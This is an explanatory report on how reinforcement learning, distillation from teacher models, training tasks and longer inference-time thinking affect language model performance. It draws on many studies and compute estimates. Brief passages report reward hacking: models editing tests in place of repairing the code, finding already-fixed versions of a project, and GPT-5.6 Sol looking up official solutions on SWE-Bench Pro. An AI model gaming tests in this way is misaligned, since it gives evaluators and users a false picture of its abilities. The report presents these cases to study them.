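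To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text and ran reinforcement learning from 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement. The experiment used one model size and measured only pass@1, so it doesn't test whether the chess results on model size, the best split and the flat pass@16 also hold for mathematics.

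### Larger models gain more from the same compute

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used finished models, which let them go much larger. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The error E, the share of attempts at new problems that fail, followed

**log E = −k(N) × log C + constant,** with **k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N).**

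C is again reinforcement learning compute, and the constant differs between model sizes. The slope k grows with the number of parameters N but never exceeds K. It reaches half of K when N equals N₀. For the base models, one fit gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The middle column below is calculated from these values.

| Parameters | Fall in error per tenfold increase in compute | Final pass@1 |
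|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 10% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 20% | 54% |
| 72 billion | 23% | 61% |

The gain in learning speed from larger models flattens above 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at equal compute, because each step takes less compute in a smaller model, so it could take more steps. The same formula, with data in place of compute, describes how much each model learned from a given number of problems. Larger models needed fewer problems, but this gain flattened in the same way.

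The evidence for a limit is thin because only one model has more than 32 billion parameters and the formula assumes a limit. Tan and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, reached about 50 percent, compared with about 59 percent for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model. Something other than size, perhaps the pretraining data, accounts for the difference.

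### When reinforcement learning can replace pretraining

The Qwen results allow a rough estimate of how much more reinforcement learning compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one. The 7-billion-parameter model would have to cut its error from 66 to 46 percent to match the final score of the 32-billion-parameter model. At a 10 percent reduction in error per tenfold increase in compute, that takes about 2,300 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The 32-billion-parameter model could match the 72-billion-parameter one with about five times as much.

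Suppose that reinforcement learning had used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, an invented but realistic share. The smaller model would need extra reinforcement learning equal to about 23 of its own pretraining runs, while pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on the same text would take only 4.6 times the compute of one such run. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the extra reinforcement learning would take about 4 percent of the compute used to pretrain it, while moving to 72 billion parameters would more than double the pretraining compute. This is a best case for reinforcement learning, because it assumes that the lines stay straight. Tan and colleagues describe the models as trained to convergence, so the scores might level off before either model reached its target.

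More reinforcement learning can make up for a somewhat weaker base model, as long as that model already solves a fair share of the problems and the aim is a good answer at the first attempt. Developers gain most from it where the model solves far more problems when given k attempts (pass@k) than when given one (pass@1). In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, even the best algorithm left pass@1 on new problems more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

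Reinforcement learning can't make up for a base model that almost never succeeds, because training then has hardly any correct rollouts to learn from. Even when training works, the base model limits how much it can add. Shen and colleagues estimated that unlimited reinforcement learning would bring their 20-million-parameter chess models to scores between 12 and 47 percent, with higher estimates for models that had lower pretraining loss. A developer with a weak base model can make reinforcement learning more likely to work by using easier problems or worked solutions from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that training on such solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, raised the share of problems a model solved at least once in k attempts, for every k they tested.

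### From small models to leading ones

Better-pretrained models probably tend to gain more from reinforcement learning beyond the cases studied. They gained more in chess, in mathematics and in two families of models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues also found that their largest model had the highest performance ceiling.

The numbers are much less likely to carry over. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, need no knowledge of the world and work on puzzles with exactly one accepted solution. Their pretraining loss also falls much faster with additional data than that of ordinary language models, which changes the value of further pretraining and therefore the best split. So the 32 percent share is no guide to what OpenAI or Google should spend. The calculation is also different for a company like Cursor, which starts from an open base model, because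 someone else has already paid for the pretraining.

The flat pass@k is the hardest result to extend to leading companies' models, because the experiments that show it used short training runs on single questions. Leading companies train for far longer, and on tasks where a model uses tools and reacts to the results. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that more training and repeated interaction with tools might produce abilities that the base model lacks. One could test this directly by sampling a leading company's base model thousands of times on problems its reasoning model solves, but outsiders can't do this without access to the base model.

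## Training problems, worked solutions and copying from stronger models

Worked solutions can help when a model solves too few problems to learn well from reinforcement learning. Two papers from early 2025 found that a strong model can learn a great deal from about a thousand worked solutions.

### A thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with solutions from a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or 7 chip-hours. The model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50 percent. (The paper's headline figure of 57 percent also relies on making the model think for longer.)

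The researchers chose the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000, mostly on mathematics. They removed badly formatted questions and any that the 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could already answer. From the rest they drew questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. The selection seemed to matter a lot. The model scored 36.7 percent on AIME when trained on 1,000 questions picked at random, and 26.7 percent, the same as before training, when the questions were spread evenly over subjects but not chosen for difficulty.

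Training on the whole pool took 394 chip-hours and gave a score of 53.3 percent on a test of 30 problems, compared with 50 percent without the extra 58,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the extra examples bring no substantial gain. But the difference is a single problem, and their 95 percent interval for the effect of using all the examples runs from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 20, so the experiment can't rule out a large benefit from more data.

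In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on only 817 chosen examples, and it scored 57.1 percent on AIME 2024. They contrast this with the 6.5 percent it scored after training on 100,000 examples from an older collection, but that comparison is flattering because the older collection made the model worse than it had been at the start. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained on 114,000 solutions from R1, which scored 50.2 percent, 7 points lower, with a dataset 140 times as large.

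Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Ye and colleagues measured 16.5 percent on AIME for the Qwen model before further training, 10 points lower than the score Muennighoff and colleagues reported. One group averaged 16 attempts per problem, while the other used a single attempt without random sampling.

Both groups think that the model could already reason and that the examples only brought this ability out. Muennighoff and colleagues call this a hypothesis, while *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, presents it as a finding. The best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who also trained an older Alibaba model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 817 examples. The older model scored only 10 percent on AIME, 47 points below the newer one. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the newer model's better pretraining text,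 especially on mathematics and code. Alibaba may have changed other things between the two versions, so the experiment shows that the starting model matters a great deal but not why.

### The compute behind a small dataset

A small dataset can take a lot of compute to make. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted each a few times, and the researchers dropped the ones it solved. R1 and other reasoning models then attempted the rest repeatedly, and the researchers kept only the problems these models often failed. The reasoning models also wrote many of the candidate solutions.

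If there were 10 million problems and the first model wrote just 500 tokens for each, the first filter would have used roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter and token. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for one pass over 817 solutions of at most 16,384 tokens each takes no more than 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even with such short answers, the first filter would have used about 27 times as much compute as one pass over the finished dataset, and the attempts by R1 required more compute still.

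Muennighoff and colleagues, too, had the Google model solve all 59,000 questions before they picked 1,000. The 7 chip-hours measure only the last step.

### What more examples add

Later models show that more examples do help, at least on hard problems. The table gives scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected for 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. Bespoke-32B comes from Bespoke Labs, and the last row is one of the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions.

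| Model | Worked solutions | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, without longer thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The first thousand examples bring about half of the gain on AIME and most of the gain on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME. The last two models learned from R1 instead of Google's model, so some of their lead may come from the better teacher.

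Smaller models seem to need more training examples. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each experiment, they changed one step in building the dataset, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

The source of the questions made a big difference. When R1 wrote all the solutions, the best collection of programming questions led to an average coding score of 27.5 percent, while one of the worst led to 7 percent. In mathematics, a collection of model-written questions did as well as the best human-written one. Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen, which fits poorly with Muennighoff and colleagues' emphasis on diversity. The groups agree that difficult questions, or questions that lead to long answers,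 are worth selecting.

Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing wrong solutions, and none brought a significant improvement. This is consistent with the s1 dataset, in which an automatic grader judged only 54 percent of the solutions correct. How well a solution explains and checks its steps seems to matter more. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems by this standard, and the best group led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst.

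Asking the teacher for up to 16 solutions to each question was another effective way to enlarge the dataset. The final version has 1.2 million examples, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 53.3 percent on AIME 2025. The group's earlier model scored 25.3 percent with 114,000 examples, and a predecessor scored 12.7 percent with 17,000. The questions and the teacher also changed between versions, so the rise isn't due to quantity alone.

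Guha and colleagues report that their model beats DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond. They measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2 percent, but the usual published figure is 49.1 percent, which would reduce the lead to less than 5 points.

### Copying R1

DeepSeek trained its small models on R1's solutions with supervised fine-tuning alone. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that these distilled models did better than a small model DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. This result would be expected if the base model limits what reinforcement learning can find, because R1 was trained from a much larger base and had already found good solutions that a small model would rarely reach by itself.

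The comparison is useful to a developer who already has R1. It says less about the total compute that a capability needs, because one of the two methods gets the teacher for free. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the text needed to distil it at around 4 billion tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter student, the sums are as follows:

| Step | FLOP |
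|---|---|
| R1 writes 4 billion tokens | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| The student trains on them once | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| R1's own reinforcement learning, from the estimates above | 5 × 10²² to 1.8 × 10²³ |
| All of R1's training | 4 × 10²⁴ |

Training the student on R1's text takes about one five-thousandth of the compute that went into R1. The student also needed its own pretraining, and each trillion tokens of that takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 250 times as much as the training on R1's text.

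How much of R1's compute to count toward a student model depends on the purpose. A company deciding what to do next can ignore it because R1 already exists, but an estimate of what it takes for a capability to appear for the first time should include all of it. Dividing it among many students is a compromise. With a hundred students, each one's share would be 4 × 10²² FLOP, still about 50 times the compute it used to learn from R1. A record of the student's own training would leave out R1's compute, which matters for laws that count training compute.

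The same gap exists for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, much of whose supervised fine-tuning was on solutions from o3-mini. Nobody outside OpenAI can fill it in, because OpenAI hasn't published o3-mini's training compute. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives 16 billion tokens for the fine-tuning. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that is 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 30 times as much as its reinforcement learning.

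Microsoft also found that o3-mini's solutions were better training data when it reasoned for longer. Models trained on these longer solutions wrote longer answers themselves, so part of the improvement comes with more computation every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI estimates the compute-equivalent gain from distillation by comparing the distilled R1 models with others. It finds that the distilled models match the others on GPQA with several times less pretraining compute, and on MATH with orders of magnitude less. Such a large difference between the two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the gain is several-fold across a broad range of tasks, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in compute but not remove it. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though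 distillation was only part of how its developers achieved that.

### Whether students can pass their teachers

None of the models trained only by copying overtook its teacher on the main tests. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is 7 points behind R1 on AIME 2024 and 9 points behind on GPQA Diamond. The gap widens quickly in smaller students. The one with 1.5 billion parameters scores 28.9 percent on AIME, compared with 79.8 for R1. The s1 model came closer to its teacher, scoring 50 percent, or 57 when made to reason for longer, against the teacher's 60. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth of abilities.

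Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra surpassed one of its teachers, R1, but only after reinforcement learning. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the model scored 66.4 percent on GPQA Diamond after supervised fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. Nvidia's researchers conclude that copying builds the foundation and that reinforcement learning is essential for going beyond the teacher. They also noticed that more fine-tuning can make the later reinforcement learning less likely to succeed, so copying as much as possible may not be the best way to overtake a teacher.

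A weaker problem-solver can be a better teacher. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored lower than R1 on the tests that Guha and colleagues used, but models trained on its solutions did better than those trained on R1's. Guha and colleagues therefore chose QwQ-32B to write the solutions for their final dataset. This helps developers with little compute, because a 32-billion-parameter teacher is much easier to run than R1.

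It is less clear whether distilled models are more brittle outside the usual benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks they may be, and points out that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it takes to be distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. But human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. The results of Guha and colleagues fit the idea that copying transfers methods better than knowledge. Their model improved greatly on new mathematics competitions, but its score fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percent on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Ye and colleagues saw broader gains. Their model, trained only on mathematics, rose from 48 to 66.7 percent on GPQA, and it also improved on mathematics exams in Chinese, although none of its training problems were in Chinese. This may be because the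 model, which has 32 billion parameters, had more knowledge to apply.

### Problems that a program can check

To build a model that is better than the available teacher models, a developer needs problems for reinforcement learning. At first these were mostly mathematics questions with known answers. More recently, companies have been buying environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can take actions. An environment might be a copy of a travel website or a folder of code. Each task sets a goal, such as finding the cheapest listing for certain dates or fixing a bug, and a grader scores the outcome.

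Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at companies that make or use environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Sellers charge four to five times as much if only one customer may use an environment. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At those task prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. By comparison, OpenAI's projected budget for research compute in 2026 is $19 billion.

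Programming tasks can also come from existing code. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that starts with 450,000 changes programmers had proposed to public projects. It keeps only changes that come with tests that fail before the change and pass afterwards, which leaves 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5 percent of the original changes. In a second method, a language model puts bugs into working code, which produces more tasks but less realistic ones. For V3.2, DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks taken from GitHub.

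Some published problem sets look much smaller. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 problems for the reasoning stage of Qwen3. But Patel and Kourabi (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that each problem had to be new to the training process and as hard as possible while still within the model's reach, and that the set had to cover many subfields. Finding such problems means running the model on many more candidates. Alibaba then ran another stage of reinforcement learning in more than 20 fields, but didn't say how many problems it used.

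Getting good training tasks is harder than getting many of them. Several people told Barber and Denain that a task is useful only if the model solves it at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time, so the set of useful tasks changes as the model improves. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the project in which a programmer has already fixed it. Patel and Kourabi report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of repairing the code. Training on tasks that reward this kind of cheating makes it more likely, and using more compute makes the problem worse.

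The compute spent on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in this argument. It also attributes the figure of 64 attempts to R1's training, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16. With 16 attempts, the total for five runs would be $600, still more than the price of a cheap task but less than that of an expensive one.

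### How often a problem can be reused

If good problems are scarce, a developer can train on the same ones repeatedly. R1-Zero's training went through its problems only 1.6 times. Tan and colleagues tested the limits of repetition by dividing their mathematics problems into smaller sets with the same mix of difficulty. They kept the total number of training examples fixed, so they repeated smaller sets more often. For example, a total of 50,000 could be 50,000 different problems used once or 2,000 problems used 25 times each.

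With up to 25 repetitions, results on new problems did not get significantly worse, but at 100 the models overfitted. Yue and colleagues had seen signs of overfitting after about 29 passes through 2,000 problems, so the limit probably lies not far above 25 and varies with the training method.

Reusing problems can partly make up for a limited supply within a field, but it doesn't replace problems from other fields. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the models of Tan and colleagues improved on new mathematics tests from primary-school level to AIME. They gained very little on programming and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. This may be one reason companies now pay for training environments in accounting, office work and customer management. One environment company's founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't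 transfer as well to other abilities.

### Gains that may come from earlier exposure

Pretraining text probably includes many published competition problems and their answers. A model trained on a test problem may have partly memorized the answer, and if further training makes it recall that answer more reliably, the result looks like better reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that shared a run of eight words with a test question, but this could not remove test questions from the base model's pretraining data. Scores on AIME 2024 are especially open to doubt because the exam took place at the start of that year, before the release of both Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent was measured on this exam.

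Newer tests are a better check, and Guha and colleagues included the 2025 AIME and the February 2025 round of HMMT, a student competition run by Harvard and MIT. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so its pretraining can't have included either. The lower half of the table shows two models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
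|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| The same after 1.2 million worked solutions | 69.0% | 53.3% | 42.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| The same after reinforcement learning, first group | 71.0% | 50.7% | 33.3% |
| The same after reinforcement learning, second group | 68.3% | 47.3% | 32.7% |

Memory of the test problems can't explain the large gains on the 2025 tests. Worked solutions added 45 points on AIME 2025 and 41 on HMMT. Reinforcement learning added 8 to 13 points on these two tests, roughly half of the 17 to 20 points it added on AIME 2024. Earlier exposure to the 2024 problems could explain some of the difference, but the newer tests may also be harder, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

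A model that learns methods from similar problems, by contrast, has gained a real ability. That ability should be credited to pretraining, even if it becomes visible only after reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, twice as much text as it had used for all of Llama 2. When a base model has been trained on that much mathematics, a small amount of later training can appear to contribute more than it does.

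### The 2026 accusations

One founder told Barber and Denain that companies that lag behind tend to choose supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. The obvious source of these solutions is a leading company's model.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that MiniMax may have been able to collect an estimated 100 billion tokens from Claude. If that figure is about right, it is 25 times the amount of text needed to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about post-training, thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model at that stage.

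The allegedly copied data could not have replaced pretraining, since DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 150 times as many. Even if the accusation is entirely correct, a company copying a stronger model would still have to build its own base model. It would probably also need its own reinforcement learning for the model to reason well in many kinds of environments, as Lambert points out. R1-Zero is evidence that DeepSeek could do that reinforcement learning.

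Copying would still make the followers less independent than they appear from their published training compute. They could stay close behind only as long as the leading companies kept selling access to their best models. The dependence can also pass from one company to the next. Cursor built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so if Moonshot used Claude's outputs for that model, Composer also benefits from Anthropic's compute. American companies can learn from Chinese models too, as Nvidia did when it used R1 as a teacher.

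## Thinking longer when the model is used

A trained reasoning model's accuracy depends on how much it writes before it answers. Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scores 55.9 percent on a test of graduate-level science when it thinks first and 41.7 percent when it doesn't, according to *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026). Its training compute is the same in both cases.

### How extra computation becomes accuracy

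A model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so it can do more computation on a hard problem only by generating more tokens. Each step it generates becomes part of its input, which lets it build on intermediate results, check them and start again after a mistake.

Inference compute can also be used to make several attempts at a problem. If a program can check the answers, only one attempt needs to be correct. Without a checker, a developer can take the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer in 40 percent of attempts and no particular wrong answer in more than 10 percent, the most common answer among many attempts will almost always be right. But if the same wrong answer turns up in half the attempts, that answer will almost always be the most common.

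Companies now sell longer thinking as an "effort" setting, which they build in different ways. Alibaba limits Qwen3's thinking by interrupting it, while Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 during training for going over a token budget, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*

A gain after reasoning training combines better use of each token with the use of many more tokens, so it is hard to say how much training contributed to a score. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't separate the two, because Epoch AI takes each model's best score across effort settings. So some of the faster growth in the index since reasoning models appeared probably comes from more computation per answer.

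### What o1's reasoning was worth in pretraining

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a sigmoid to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. In its simplest form, such a curve is

**log-odds of the score = a + b × log₁₀(pretraining compute).**

The curve gives the training compute that an ordinary GPT model should need to match o1's score. The compute-equivalent gain is this amount divided by GPT-4o's training compute.

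In an invented example, the ordinary model scores 50 percent and its reasoning version 75 percent, a rise of 1.10 in log-odds. If b is 1.15, the gain is 10^(1.10/1.15), or about 9. If b is 0.8, the same scores give a gain of about 24, so the estimated gain depends heavily on the fitted value of b.

Epoch AI found a gain of about 9 for o1 on GPQA. Across GPQA, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME, it estimates that early reasoning models brought a gain of around 10. The same method gave similar results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with values between 1 and 100.

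These estimates assume that o1 grew out of GPT-4o and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which neither company has confirmed in those terms. They also assume that the base model performed as well as its compute predicted. If GPT-4o did better, the method attributes the difference to reasoning. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain but considers them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

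Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so its gain over the older Claude can be roughly divided between training and extended thinking. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to each on a log scale, so if the total is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3. But even without extended thinking, the model writes two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so the half credited to training includes some effect of extra inference compute.

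The gain also doesn't apply to every kind of task. In Epoch AI's data, reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and they improved little at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photo. On most of the others they gained more than 5 percentage points.

### Ord's comparison from the o1 chart

A company can improve a reasoning model by doing more reinforcement learning or by letting the model think longer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1, has two charts that allow a comparison. One plots single-attempt accuracy on AIME against reinforcement learning compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, both with compute on a logarithmic scale.

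Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used them in 2025 to argue that reinforcement learning scales poorly. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, as Ord reports in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* A hundredfold is two factors of ten, so the gains per factor of ten are

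- inference: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points
- reinforcement learning: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points.

Ord rounds the second slope to half of the first, or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Raising accuracy by 60 points through reinforcement learning then takes four tenfold increases (60 / 15 = 4), or 10,000 times the compute. With the unrounded slope of 16.5 points, the figure is about 4,300. Measuring the gains in log-odds, which suits an S-shaped curve better, gives about 11,000. The chart is only precise enough to place the figure in the thousands or around ten thousand.

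OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a similar result. Across o1 and o3, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26 to 88 percent. By Ord's rule, ten times the reinforcement learning should improve accuracy as much as about three times the thinking (the square root of 10 is 3.2). This fits another chart, in which o3 needs about a third of o1's tokens to reach the same score. Ord sees the same ratio between GPT-5 and o3, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had.

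Reinforcement learning's poor scaling didn't matter while it used little compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase takes it from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute, which raises total training compute by only about 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains from reasoning will have to come from longer thinking, which takes more compute every time the model is used.

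### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with part of this. It accepts that more inference often takes less compute than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by making longer outputs useful.

The 10,000-fold figure is doubtful because it relies on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers are the lesser problem, since a later version of the o1 chart, which Ord reproduces, has relative labels that confirm the hundredfold range. The small number of points is still a weakness, as is the reliance on one company's models and mostly one kind of test.

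Methods have probably also improved since o1 and o3. Epoch AI cites a much smaller-scale study in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. If the slope for reinforcement learning in the o1 chart doubled, it would match the slope for inference, and Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to about a hundredfold. However, the sigmoid curves for reinforcement learning show that the steep middle section eventually flattens.

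### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Epoch AI also objects that expensive thinking soon becomes cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and better chips.

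Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found the same range. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, and measured how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate technical progress, they looked at open models, which face more price competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. They attributed the remaining fall in cost, about threefold a year, to algorithms, a category that here includes better data and distillation.

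The five- to tenfold decline covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues included the others, the decline was nearly half as large. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Its index doesn't count how many tokens a task takes, so it doesn't show whether completing a task became cheaper.

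Meanwhile, running the best models on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. At a fixed cost, GPQA scores improved at about half the observed rate. Ord is therefore right about users who always want the best available result, but users whose needs stay the same soon pay much less.

Rising costs matter less if the tasks are also becoming more valuable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the inference cost of tasks with what a person would charge for them. For tasks of the length that each leading model completes in half of its attempts, successive models had not become more expensive relative to human workers.

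### What more effort adds to current models

The value of thinking longer varies greatly between tasks, according to measurements from 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 makes answers 2.0 to 3.1 times as long and smoothly improves scores on eight reasoning benchmarks. The average score rises by 9.2 points for about 2.5 times the tokens. At that rate, ten times the tokens would add about 23 points, not far below the 30 points in the o1 chart.

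Sun and colleagues tested eight current models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers a simpler task, choosing the right meaning of a word in a sentence.

| Model | Test | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
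| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-5 Nano | word meanings | 77.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | word meanings | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | word meanings | 93.1% | 92.9% |

The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol occurs between its two highest settings. At the highest, the model solved five tasks it had failed at the second-highest, but failed eight it had solved there. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and in a separate test with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. The drop therefore doesn't prove that more thinking hurts, but it suggests that the last step up in effort can bring little or no benefit. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

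Higher effort can also raise scores in ways unrelated to reasoning. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official solution in the project's history on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and on 75 percent at the highest setting tested. When Sun and colleagues removed that history and restricted internet access, the model's score at the highest setting fell from 77 to 59 percent.

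The UK's AI Security Institute tested much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The institute gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let them submit several answers. The token totals include everything the models read and wrote.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
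|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the usual token limits were already high. HealthBench is clearer evidence that thinking longer can stop helping, since using 625 times as many tokens added almost nothing to the score. The FrontierMath result is an average over only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

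These gains include the benefit of repeated attempts, because a problem counted as solved if any submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they were told whether each answer was correct. A mathematician with a proof checker or a programmer with good tests can expect something like the larger gain, but someone asking for medical advice has no such way to check the answers.

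### How far thinking can replace training

If a model already solves some problems of a given kind, more inference compute can replace a lot of training. Wei et al. cite a result by Snell and colleagues in which a small model that used inference compute well beat one 14 times its size on such problems. Ord cites two older estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. One of them comes from board games, so the ratio is only a rough guide for language models.

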